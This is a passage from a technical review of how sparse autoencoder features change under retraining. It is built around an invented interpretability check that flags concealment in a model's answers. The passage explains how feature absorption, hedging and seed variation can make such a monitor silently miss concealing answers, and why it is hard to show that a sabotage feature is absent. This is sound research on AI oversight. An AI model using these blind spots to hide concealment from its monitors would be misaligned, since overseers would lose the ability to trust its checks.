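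"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents to see how commonly a single latent combines several concepts. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each decoder vector. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

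To test whether these decompositions made sense, a language model read the labels of the pieces and tried to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The pieces also closely resembled latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the decompositions miss nearly half of that variation.

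Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Small dictionaries are incomplete, and the latents of large ones can often be broken down. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, but their methods don't identify that size. They studied only two language models and no SAE as large as Templeton and colleagues'.

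Reconstruction error doesn't reveal a natural dictionary size either. In their eight GPT-2 SAEs, the error fell with each doubling of the dictionary, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, although the improvements got smaller.

### Whether splitting ever ends

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that features need not stop splitting as the dictionary grows. With an L1 penalty and no limit on size, one of the best possible dictionaries has a separate latent for every data point. If this is right, a developer can't assume that there is a dictionary size beyond which the features stay the same.

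For example, the latents (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct the point (3, 4) with strengths 3 and 4, for an L1 penalty of 7. A single latent pointing at it, (0.6, 0.8), reconstructs it with strength 5, for a penalty of 5. Whenever two latents are both used to reconstruct a data point, adding a latent for that point alone reduces the penalty.

The structure of the data can still limit how many latents a dictionary uses. In the same work, a dictionary with 30 latents trained on points arranged in a cross used only four, one for each arm. Four are enough because every point on an arm lies in the same direction from the centre.

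*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that, in small networks that solve three simple logic tasks, the number of SAE features levelled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the width of the network, provided the L1 penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty the number kept growing, and with a very strong one the SAE found no features. These networks had 64 neurons and a small, known number of things to represent. Language models probably have far more varied activations, and nobody has found a size at which their dictionaries stop changing.

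### Latents that stop firing

Splitting need not harm a check if the developer can find all the latents that a feature splits into. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B with two latents for tokens that start with L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. A check for such tokens could use both.

They also found a more serious failure, which they call feature absorption. In another SAE for the same model, latent 6510 appeared to fire on tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.81. But it did not fire on the word "short", although the model could identify the word's first letter.

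Another latent, 1085, fired instead. It fires on forms of the word "short", and its decoder vector points slightly in the "starts with S" direction. The vector's cosine similarity with a classifier trained to detect that property was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fired on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other words, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component from latent 1085, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer, so the component had been supplying the spelling information.

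Absorption happens because it makes the SAE sparser. Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which a general feature is present in 25 percent of inputs and a specific one in 5 percent, always together with the general one. Two possible sets of latents reconstruct these inputs exactly:

| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feature only | 20% | General | General |
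| General and specific features | 5% | General and specific | Specific only |
| Average number active | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

After absorption, the decoder vector of the specific latent contains both features, so the general latent can stay inactive. The trained SAE learned this version. When the two features occurred independently, the SAE recovered both correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and they concluded that adjusting size or sparsity would not remove it. The exact rates are less reliable than the general finding. The researchers counted a case only when one latent dominated the effect on the model's answer, using thresholds they had chosen by inspecting the data. They consider their count an underestimate because it misses cases in which several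 latents share the absorbed feature. All the tests concerned first letters, so the rate for a concept like concealment is unknown.

The invented check would be vulnerable to absorption. Suppose the developer moves from 32,768 latents to 131,072, and the new dictionary has a latent for hiding losses from investors. Hiding losses is a form of concealment, so the new latent can absorb the general concealment feature on these passages. The counterpart of latent 14,203 then does not activate on them. If an answer hides losses and conceals nothing else, the counterpart's highest activation is zero, and the check clears the answer however low the developer sets the positive threshold $T$.

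If such answers made up a tenth of all concealing answers, and the old check caught 80 percent of each kind, the new one would catch only 72 percent overall. The developer could easily overlook the drop, because the latent would still fire on most examples and the same label would still fit.

Comparing the vectors of the old and new latents might not reveal the problem either. In the artificial data, the decoder vector of the general latent still matched its feature perfectly after absorption. The encoder vector has to change, but not necessarily by much. Let $f_0$ be the general feature and $f_1$ the specific one, at right angles and each of length one. Without a bias, the shortest encoder vector that gives 1 on $f_0$ and 0 on $f_0 + f_1$ is $f_0 - f_1$, and

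$$\cos(f_0 - f_1,\ f_0) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.707$$

So a latent that has lost all the specific cases could just pass Paulo and Belrose's test, which requires both cosines to exceed 0.7.

Splitting can also leave a latent active but below the old threshold. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which analyses latents through the model's weights, points out that a method that examines each latent separately gets a weaker signal when several latents share a concept. The check could have the same problem. If latent 14,203 used to fire at 6 and the threshold is 5, two successors that fire together at 3 each would both stay below it. Lowering the threshold or summing the two latents would restore the check, provided the developer found both.

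### Too few active latents, or too few latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how L0 affects the features an SAE learns. They found that an SAE mixes features that tend to occur together if L0 is too low, and finds degenerate solutions that also mix features if L0 is too high. They also report that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

A small example shows why a low L0 leads to mixing. Suppose an SAE has two latents for two features at right angles. Each feature occurs alone in a third of the inputs, and both occur together in the remaining third. With $k = 1$, latents that point exactly at the features leave an average squared error of 0.33, because one feature is missing whenever both occur. Turning each latent 22.5 degrees towards the other lowers the error to about 0.20. With $k = 2$, the exact latents leave no error, so turning them cannot reduce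 it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure to guide the search for the right L0. It indicated the correct L0 on artificial data. On language models, the L0 it indicated matched the one at which small groups of latents worked best as classifiers.

The best L0 may also depend on the layer and the task. In the first-letter tests, Chanin and colleagues got the highest F1 scores with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the results varied from letter to letter. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to fire wrongly only rarely but miss many cases, while a high L0 had the opposite effect. A check for concealment might justify a higher L0 because human reviewers see only the answers it flags, so they can dismiss a false alarm but can't catch a missed case.

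In TopK SAEs, a higher $k$ makes features recur less often across seeds. A developer who raises $k$ to get a cleaner latent for concealment may have more trouble finding it again after retraining.

Dictionaries that are too small cause similar mixing, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) attributes to the reconstruction loss. An SAE without enough latents for every feature can lower its error by representing several features imperfectly instead of one perfectly. On artificial data with features that tended not to occur together, a stronger L1 penalty did not prevent this, but an SAE with enough latents learned the true features.

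The simplest case has one latent and two features, of which the specific one occurs only together with the general one. Let $p$ be the share of inputs with only the general feature and $q$ the share with both. If the features are at right angles and have length one, a latent turned by an angle $\theta$ from the general feature towards the specific one has an average error of

$$p\,\sin^2\theta + q\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

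The error is smallest where $\tan 2\theta = 2q/p$. If both kinds of input are equally common, the best angle is about 32 degrees and the error is 0.19, compared with 0.50 for a latent that points exactly at the general feature.

In a small dictionary, a latent for concealment might therefore also respond to something that often accompanies it, such as talk of money. It would then fire too weakly on concealment that doesn't involve money, and might also fire on harmless talk of money. A larger dictionary reduces this problem but allows more absorption, so the developer can't avoid both problems by making the dictionary very small or very large.

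### The text the SAE trains on

The angle in the hedging example depends only on how often the two features occur together in the training text. The best angle rises to 40 degrees if the combination is three times as common as the general feature alone, and falls to 17 degrees if it is a third as common. Two SAEs with the same seed and settings could therefore learn different directions for concealment if one trained on business news and the other on fiction.

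There is little direct evidence on how the choice of training text changes the features. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) comes closest. Its training method disrupts patterns of words occurring together, and it consistently reduced absorption on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. This result fits the explanation from the artificial data, in which absorption appeared only when one feature depended on the other, but it doesn't show how much the features would differ between two ordinary text collections.

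A new text collection may require other settings to change. *Sparse but Wrong* treats the correct L0 as a property of an SAE on a given training distribution, so a value chosen for one collection might be wrong for another. Bricken and colleagues found that more training data made features sharper and easier to interpret, although they judged this by eye.

### Nested dictionaries

The main response to splitting and absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a single dictionary with nested groups of latents, each containing the previous group, up to the full dictionary. Each group must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. The group sizes are chosen at random at every training step.

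The first group has few latents, so they have to represent general features. Later groups can add detail, but a general latent can no longer stay inactive when a specific latent in a later group covers the same input, because the reconstruction without that later group would be less accurate.

The artificial data from the absorption experiment shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose the first group contains the general latent but not the specific one. Both features occur together on 5 percent of inputs. If the general latent does not fire on those inputs, the first group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the general latent fires, the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the first group's average error.

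In return, it lowers the average L1 penalty by about $0.03\,\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. Chanin and colleagues used a weight of 0.00003, so the reduction is negligible in comparison. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar test on artificial data. As expected, an ordinary SAE absorbed the general features, while a Matryoshka SAE of the same size recovered them.

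A dictionary trained for several reconstructions at once will usually reconstruct the activations somewhat worse than one trained only for the full reconstruction, and at the optimum it can't do better. Each training step also takes more computation because it has to produce several reconstructions.

Hedging is another likely drawback, since the first group acts as a small dictionary. In the example above, the general feature occurs alone in 20 percent of inputs and with the specific one in 5 percent. If the first group had only one latent and were trained only on its own reconstruction, the formula for hedging would put that latent 13 degrees away from the general feature. In a Matryoshka SAE, a latent for concealment may therefore still fire on hidden losses but tilt slightly towards the most common kind of concealment.

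*C²R* (2026) tries to reduce splitting and absorption without dividing the dictionary. It attributes both problems to ordinary training, which rewards sparsity on each input separately, and adds a loss term that encourages the SAE to choose latents consistently across a batch of inputs. It reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. If other groups can confirm this result, the method offers a better tradeoff than the Matryoshka design appears to.

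### Whether one configuration is best

*SAEBench* (2025) is the best-known attempt at a standard test for choosing among the many designs and settings. It includes tests of reconstruction, absorption, the quality of automatic labels and the removal of unwanted knowledge from a model. In another of its tests, sparse probing, a classifier has to recognise a property such as the language of a text or a person's profession from a few latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calls these tests proxies, because researchers don't know a language model's true features and can only measure things that good features should make possible.

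*HiPACE* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs did best at moderate L0 in SAEBench. This supports the Matryoshka design only within that range of sparsity, and it doesn't determine which dictionary size to use. A developer would still have to decide which tests matter.

Which SAE scores best can also depend on the test. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider benchmarks on real language models too noisy to show whether a new design is an improvement, so they built a large set of artificial activations with known features. As with real language models, better reconstruction did not reliably mean better latents, and changing L0 to reduce missed cases increased false alarms, and vice versa. One design, which picks latents one at a time to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise without learning the true features.

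High scores may not even require much learning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good average score is therefore weak support for relying on any single latent. The developer of the check on latent 14,203 would learn more from a few hundred answers that people have labelled as concealing or not.

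### Reasons for a setting

The developer can use such a test to justify a setting. For example, *Med-SegLens* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that outline structures in medical images, compares dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times the size of the activation vector. The smallest dictionary had broad features that were harder to interpret, and the largest dictionary split features and had many dead latents, so the paper uses a factor of 16. Another engineer could repeat the comparison, disagree with the criteria, or ask for a different factor in another application.

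There is no comparable argument for choosing seed 42 over seed 43. The developer can record the seed, which helps to rebuild the same SAE, or train ten SAEs with different seeds and keep the one that detects concealment best. But the test result supports only that SAE. It gives no reason to expect seed 42 to do well on the next model, whereas a reason for choosing a larger dictionary or a higher L0 may still apply.

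Keeping the settings fixed also makes comparisons easier. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* notes that feature counts change systematically with the configuration, but that networks analysed under the same configuration still differ meaningfully. A developer checking whether a new model conceals more than the old one should therefore keep the dictionary size the same and label any change of setting as a change to the tool.

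If a developer trains one SAE at each of three sizes and keeps the best, that SAE may have scored highest because of its seed rather than its size. Suppose SAEs of the same size but with different seeds catch between 70 and 80 percent of the concealing answers. With only one SAE per size, a lead of 5 percentage points is then weak evidence that one size is better, and the developer needs several seeds at each size to justify the choice.

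## Whether a retrained tool reaches the same verdict

Testing several seeds shows how much a check's accuracy varies, but its users mostly care about its verdicts, meaning which answers it flags and which it clears. Retraining may change the tool's latents, its measured performance, or its verdicts on individual answers. Two versions of the tool can perform equally well on a set of answers while flagging different ones, although identical verdicts guarantee identical performance on that set. Both performance and verdicts can stay the same even if the latents change.

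### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose the old and new versions of the check on latent 14,203 judge the same 100 answers, and each gets 90 right. The number of disagreements depends on how many of their errors coincide:

| Errors of the two versions | Both right | Only old right | Only new right | Both wrong | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same 10 answers | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
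| Independent of each other | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| On different answers | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

If the two versions each make $e$ errors and share $b$ of them, they disagree on $2(e-b)$ answers. An accuracy score determines $e$ but not $b$.

The share of answers on which two versions agree can also mislead if the concept is rare. Suppose both versions of the check use a 99th-percentile threshold, as Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview did, so each flags 100 of 10,000 answers. Even if no answer is on both lists, the versions agree on 9,800 answers, or 98 percent. Comparing only the flagged answers is more informative.

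Even a latent that recurs well could flag quite a different set of answers after retraining. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of a stable latent and its match. If the highest activations of two such latents on each answer followed a joint normal distribution with that correlation, the new version would flag only about 54 of the 100 answers that the old one flagged. Real activations are not normally distributed, so the figure is only illustrative, but a high threshold magnifies small differences between latents.

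### Similar scores from different features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs can perform similarly without learning the same features. They trained four types of SAE on random samples of 5, 25 or 50 million activations from Pythia 160M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. They compared each SAE's SAEBench results and features with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature.

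The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Loss recovered is 1 if the language model predicts text as well with the reconstruction as with the original activations, and 0 if it does as badly as with the activations set to zero. The probe measures how well a single latent can be used to recognise a given concept. The first two result columns give average differences from the reference.

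| Training activations | Loss recovered | Probe accuracy | Features shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | −0.007 | +0.022 | 2.2% |
| 25 million | −0.002 | +0.036 | 16.9% |
| 50 million | −0.002 | +0.006 | 28.9% |

An SAE that shared 2 percent of its features with the reference did about as well as the reference at single-latent detection. The differences in probe accuracy were not statistically significant, but the test covered only a few SAE settings and could have missed a real difference. Other scores were less stable, including how well suppressing latents removed knowledge from the model, which varied widely with the amount of data, the SAE type and the sparsity.

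The choice of data mattered as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues also tried selecting activations that lay far apart instead of choosing them at random. This gave better label scores in 79 percent of matched comparisons, but generally worse reconstruction. A developer who changes only how the training pipeline samples activations may get a tool with different strengths.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will learn the same features as one trained on all of it as the amount of data grows. The conditions include that only one set of features minimises the loss and that training finds it. Both are doubtful for real SAEs, so the theorem doesn't show that enough data will make their features recur.

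The shared percentages may be higher than ordinary retraining would give. Two of the paper's three example pairs of matched latents have the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 latents, this would almost never happen by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. If so, the comparison varied the data but not the seed.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the amount of data. According to the paper, the number of training steps was fixed and each selected activation was used once. But at a batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 batches, compared with 244,000 for the reference. The SAEs with little data may therefore have agreed poorly because they trained for so few steps.

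Ghosh and colleagues report average scores, which can't show whether probes on two SAEs make mistakes on the same examples. Their results support the claim that a developer can find a comparably good detector after retraining, but they don't measure how many individual verdicts would change.

### A stability claim in physics networks

*PhysSAE* claims that what its latents do is stable across seeds, even though the latents themselves are not. It trains three networks with different seeds for each of six physics equations, such as the heat equation, and then three SAEs with different seeds on each network. Only 1 to 2 percent of latents had a match above 0.7 in another SAE trained on the same network.

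The paper calls the concentration of a latent's effect stable. For each physical quantity, such as the temperature gradient, it finds the latent that tracks that quantity best, removes the latent's contribution, and measures what share of the region of space and time contains 80 percent of the change in the network's output. A small share means the latent acts in a specific place.

The paper claims that this share is stable across seeds of the physics network, not across seeds of the SAE. Its published procedure uses only the first of the three SAEs trained for each network, so it doesn't test whether the other two would give the same result. Stability across networks would still be interesting, because each network has different activations and needs its own SAE. However, the paper says the standard deviation is below 0.05 for four of the six equations, while the table it cites lists values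 from 0.11 to 0.33 for all six. Those values may also include differences between physical quantities, in which case the paper doesn't report the standard deviation across network seeds alone.

The comparison with control latents is also hard to interpret. Under the paper's definition, a negative score means the chosen latent acts more locally than the controls, but PhysSAE reports positive average scores for four equations and presents them as successes. It is therefore weak evidence that function recurs when latents don't.

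### Replacing a latent with its match

Li's removal test on image models directly compares the function of matched latents from SAEs trained with different seeds. A pair passed if removing either latent changed the model's output in nearly the same way, and 12, 41 and 70 percent of pairs passed in the three main settings. When Li instead paired each latent with another latent's match, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, so chance does not explain the original passes.

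Fewer latents passed consistently across the five SAEs in each setting. Only 8, 33 and 58 percent of the sampled latents passed along with their matches in all four other SAEs. A developer who retrained once and found a good replacement would have limited assurance that the next retraining would also produce one.

Li tested whether several of the second SAE's latents could together produce the same effect as the first latent, by fitting a weighted combination of all the second SAE's latents to the first latent's contribution. Out of 2,560 pairs in each setting, the number that passed rose only slightly, from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852. Where the original match was weak, with either cosine at 0.7 or below, the combination almost never passed.

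This suggests that a developer can't reliably repair a missing feature by adding up a few substitutes, but it doesn't show that the second SAE lacks the information. In the earlier example of a plane covered by three latents, the second SAE represents the input (3, 0) with two latents that also fire separately on other inputs. A fixed weighting of those two latents can't express "only when both fire".

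The invented check only reads a latent, so it depends on agreement between activations, which may take longer to develop than agreement between decoder vectors. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training brought decoder vectors from different seeds closer together, while measures of activation and function lagged behind. It recommends reporting agreement between activations on new data alongside decoder similarity.

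### Steering, circuits and comparisons of models

Researchers also use SAE latents to steer a model, adding a direction to its activations to change its behaviour. The clearest test of whether steering still works when the SAE is retrained with a new seed is in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), which studies AION-1, a model that estimates properties of galaxies. AION-1 receives an image and a mask, produced by survey software, that marks where the galaxy is. If the mask is in the wrong place, the model's estimates collapse.

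The experiment used 15 SAEs trained with different sizes, sparsity levels and seeds. For each SAE, a steering direction was built from the latents that fired much more with a correct mask than with a displaced one. The outcome measure was how much of the lost performance returned after adding this direction. Every method used a direction of the same length.

| Steering direction | Performance recovered |
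|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| SAEs with 2,048 latents and $k=32$, three seeds | 62.8%, 63.9%, 45.5% |
| All 15 SAEs, median | 52.2% |
| Difference in means | 64.3% |
| Principal component analysis | 68.1–73.4% |
| Best SAE | 74.7% |

The difference in means is the average activation with correct masks minus the average with displaced masks. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most. Even average performance can depend on the seed. The scores for the three seeds in the second row span 18.4 percentage points, so a developer with a pass mark of 60 percent would have accepted two of these SAEs and rejected the third.

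The developer could not have detected this problem from reconstruction error. The SAE with the best reconstruction recovered 53.5 percent, while the SAE that steered best had worse than average reconstruction. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* concludes that a steering test of one seed is uninformative about SAEs in general. The result covers one task in one model, but it is a strong reason to distrust a single run.

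Evidence on circuits, which are sets of latents connected across layers, is less direct. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports stability across two seeds on Gemma 2 2B, but the seeds determined only the example texts, and the SAEs stayed the same. The connections in the circuits overlapped by 77 percent in one task and 58 percent in a sycophancy task. The steering directions had average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Each direction averages many latents, so it can stay nearly the same when some of them change. It is unknown whether this stability would hold for newly trained SAEs.

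Conclusions about a whole dictionary may be easier to reproduce than conclusions about one latent. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained SAEs on language models with some of their weights removed. At the 0.7 threshold, fewer than 4 percent of latents had a unique match across seeds. But as more weights were removed, the match rate fell similarly for different pairs of seeds, in one case from 2.7 to 2.1 percent. In most conditions, the standard deviation between pairs was below 0.2 percentage points. An auditor could perhaps rely on such a trend to compare two models, but not to judge a particular answer.

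### Simpler detectors

A developer who already knows what to detect may be able to use a linear probe instead of an SAE. A linear probe is a classifier trained directly on the model's activations with labelled examples. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold.

Linear probes also avoid most of the seed problem. One common kind is logistic regression with a penalty on large squared weights. Its loss is convex with a single minimum, so training on the same examples produces nearly the same weights from any starting point. Computing a difference in means involves no randomness. Both detectors still change with the labelled examples and the model, but the developer doesn't have to search for a missing latent.

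Greater accuracy would make SAE detectors easier to justify, but most comparisons have not found them more accurate than ordinary methods. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on SAE latents under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported the same year that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than SAE probes did, and gave SAE research a lower priority.

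The astronomy results support the same conclusion, although they concern steering rather than detection. Thirteen of the 15 SAEs did worse than the difference in means, which takes a single subtraction to compute. One SAE beat every simpler method, so the approach can work, but no one could have identified that SAE beforehand from its reconstruction error.

SAEs still have an advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for, because a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept. Anthropic found its latents for fake content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without such examples. A developer might sensibly use an SAE to find a concept and then train a probe to detect it.

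### Whether features only have to work

On one view, this instability does not matter if the tool works. A developer can test the retrained check on labelled answers, and the result is valid whether or not the check's latent is a true unit of the model. Ghosh and colleagues' probes support this view, as does Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features carry most of the signal the model uses for prediction. Aviation practice also partly supports it, since a user can qualify a tool at TQL-5 without knowing how it works inside.

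A test directly supports only verdicts on answers like those in the test. A language model will be used in situations that the test didn't include, and concealment is rare enough that even a large sample of ordinary answers may contain few cases. Averages over ordinary text are also a poor measure of rare latents. To trust the check in new situations, the developer needs some reason to think that latent 14,203 will keep tracking concealment. The obvious reason would be that the model itself represents concealment in this direction, but that claim needs more support than an accuracy score.

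Paulo and Belrose doubt that SAEs reveal the model's own representations, because the features depend so much on the seed. If one SAE has a single latent for concealment and another has separate latents for tact, secrecy and fraud, a report that the model treats concealment as one concept would describe the first SAE as much as the model. Requiring a feature to recur across seeds seems a reasonable minimum for claims about how the model divides up its concepts.

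A narrower claim, about what specific directions do in the model, requires less agreement between SAEs. A latent's decoder vector is a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers can test its effect by suppressing it. Anthropic's suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is evidence about the directions it tested even if no other SAE would have found them.

Recurrence isn't enough either, because a feature can recur reliably without causing the behaviour an auditor wants to explain. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo studied a language model before and after further training on mathematics. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set of latents for two models, to find features specific to the retrained version. These features passed a reproducibility check across seeds. But in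 a test with 100 paired cases, removing them had no detectable task-specific effect compared with removing random features of similar strength, though a test of that size could have missed a small effect.

Both views seem right, but for different uses. A developer can rely on a detector's measured performance as long as it is used in conditions close to those of the test. If the developer claims more than the test covers, the instability of the features matters again, and the evidence so far doesn't settle how much more the developer can claim.

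### Claims of absence

Claims that a model lacks a feature are the hardest to support. An auditor might report that a model has no feature for sabotage because no latent in the SAE responds to it. One latent and a convincing experiment are enough to show that a feature is present, but to show that it is absent, the auditor has to rule out that the SAE failed to learn it. This is difficult because SAEs trained with different seeds each miss features that others find.

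More SAEs help only if each has a fair chance of finding the feature. Suppose the auditor initially considers it equally likely that the model has the feature or lacks it. If each SAE would find an existing feature with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $n$ SAEs find nothing, the probability that the feature exists is

$$\frac{(1-p)^n}{1+(1-p)^n}$$

| Chance that one SAE finds the feature | After 1 SAE | After 5 SAEs | After 10 SAEs |
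|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 44% | 25% | 10% |
| 5% | 49% | 44% | 37% |

If a feature has a 5 percent chance of appearing in each SAE, ten SAEs that find nothing are only weak evidence that it is absent. The auditor also doesn't know which row applies, because one can estimate a reappearance probability only for a latent that some SAE has already found. If the model represents sabotage in a form that SAEs of this design can't learn, the chance is zero, and every one of them will miss it, however many the auditor trains.

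Each time the invented check clears an answer, it relies on a smaller claim of absence, that the answer conceals nothing. The latent may not fire for that reason, but a more specific latent may also have absorbed the case, or the retrained latent may respond to a different kind of concealment. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives an extreme example on artificial data. In the worse of its two SAEs, 17 of 22 matched latents did not fire on any of the 500 samples that contained only the feature each was matched to. One of those 17 had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its true feature.

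If a developer chose that latent for its direction, the check would never flag the feature when it occurs alone. Nobody reviews cleared answers, so the developer may not find out from using the check that retraining has changed which concealing answers it misses.

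## Training methods that make features recur

Retraining would be less of a problem if every run learned nearly the same latents. Several groups have tried to achieve this by restricting the decoder vectors, changing the training procedure, choosing different training text or combining several runs. The gains are sometimes large, but some come from a shared starting point or from discarding most of the dictionary.

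### Decoder vectors tied to the data

An ordinary SAE can place a decoder vector anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict this freedom by building each decoder vector as a weighted average of reference points from the data:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $C$ are the reference points, and each row of $W$ holds one latent's weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one. With the reference points (1, 0) and (0, 1), weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give the vector (0.25, 0.75), but no allowed weights give a vector pointing towards (−1, 0). The strict version has no $\Lambda$, while the relaxed version adds it as a small, bounded correction that lets the SAE reconstruct about as well as an ordinary one.

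Fel and colleagues grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres as reference points. They trained SAEs with 2,000 latents on DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and measured the mean cosine similarity after Hungarian matching across four runs. The relaxed archetypal SAEs scored 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK and 0.710 for ReLU with an L1 penalty. The archetypal SAEs explained 89.3 percent of the variance, almost as much as TopK's 89.5 percent.

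The method requires clustering the data first, and it has many more decoder weights to train. Each latent has 32,000 weights instead of the 768 entries of its decoder vector. For the 32,768 latents of the invented check, $W$ would contain about a billion numbers.

Part of the 0.927 may come from the shared starting point that Brzozowski and Chung identified. The published code keeps the reference points fixed and starts each latent at the reference point with the same number. But Brzozowski and Chung tested a language model, so it is unclear how much of the gain on DINOv2 would disappear with different starting points.

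### A penalty that removes most of the dictionary

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, by Jedryszek and Crook, adds an L2 penalty to the loss, based on the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights. In the main experiments, the decoder vectors have a fixed length of one, so the penalty shrinks only the encoder weights.

They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds. Among latents still alive after training, the penalty raised the share that passed Paulo and Belrose's test from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But it also killed about 90 percent of the latents, leaving only 1,699 at $k = 40$. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from fewer than 330 to about 600.

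Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly finds a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one to check. The starting figure of under 2 percent is also unusually low. Lim and colleagues found 64 percent of latents stable on the same model with other settings, so the penalty may have made up for a poor baseline.

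Adding a surviving latent's direction to the model's activations changed the output in the expected way in 13.0 percent of trials with the penalty and 6.3 percent without it. The 13.0 percent figure excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE, because the labelling pipeline produced no valid explanation for them. If their trials count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8.0 percent.

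The penalty is risky for a check on rare behaviour. Latents that rarely activate contribute little to the average reconstruction, so they may well be among those that die.

### Putting the latents in order

The ordinary SAE loss stays the same when the latents are reordered. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) remove this freedom by training the SAE to reconstruct the activations from the first latent alone, from the first two, from the first three, and so on. The first latent contributes to every reconstruction, which pushes the most widely useful features to the front. Matryoshka SAEs train on only a few of these group sizes.

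Wang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the lowest loss is reached only by the true dictionary with its features sorted from most to least common. The data must consist of exact sparse sums with non-negative strengths, and the dictionary must meet the spark condition. (Two equally common features could still swap places.)

To measure order, they match the latents of two SAEs and compute the rank correlation between their positions. If latent $j$ in one SAE matches latent $\mu(j)$ in the other, it is

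$$\text{Ord} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{F}(j-\mu(j))^2}{F(F^2-1)}$$

On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents and nine seeds, this correlation approached 0.8. By the formula, a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a typical displacement of about 750 places, so a developer could use a latent's old number only as a hint about where to search.

The early latents of Ordered SAEs were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs with random group sizes, but only up to a point between latents 1,024 and 2,048. Over the whole dictionary, the Matryoshka SAEs were more stable. A latent for something as rare as concealment would probably come late in the order, where the method helps least. Ordered SAEs also take more computation, and their reconstructions on Gemma were slightly worse.

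Wang and colleagues also varied the training text on Pythia 70M. Agreement was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower when the two SAEs trained on different broad text collections, the Pile and Dolma, than when both trained on the same one. With the same seed, ordered SAEs trained on different collections had a mean cosine of 0.8 over the whole dictionary. They suspect that the late latents had barely moved from their shared starting weights.

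### Controlling how often latents fire

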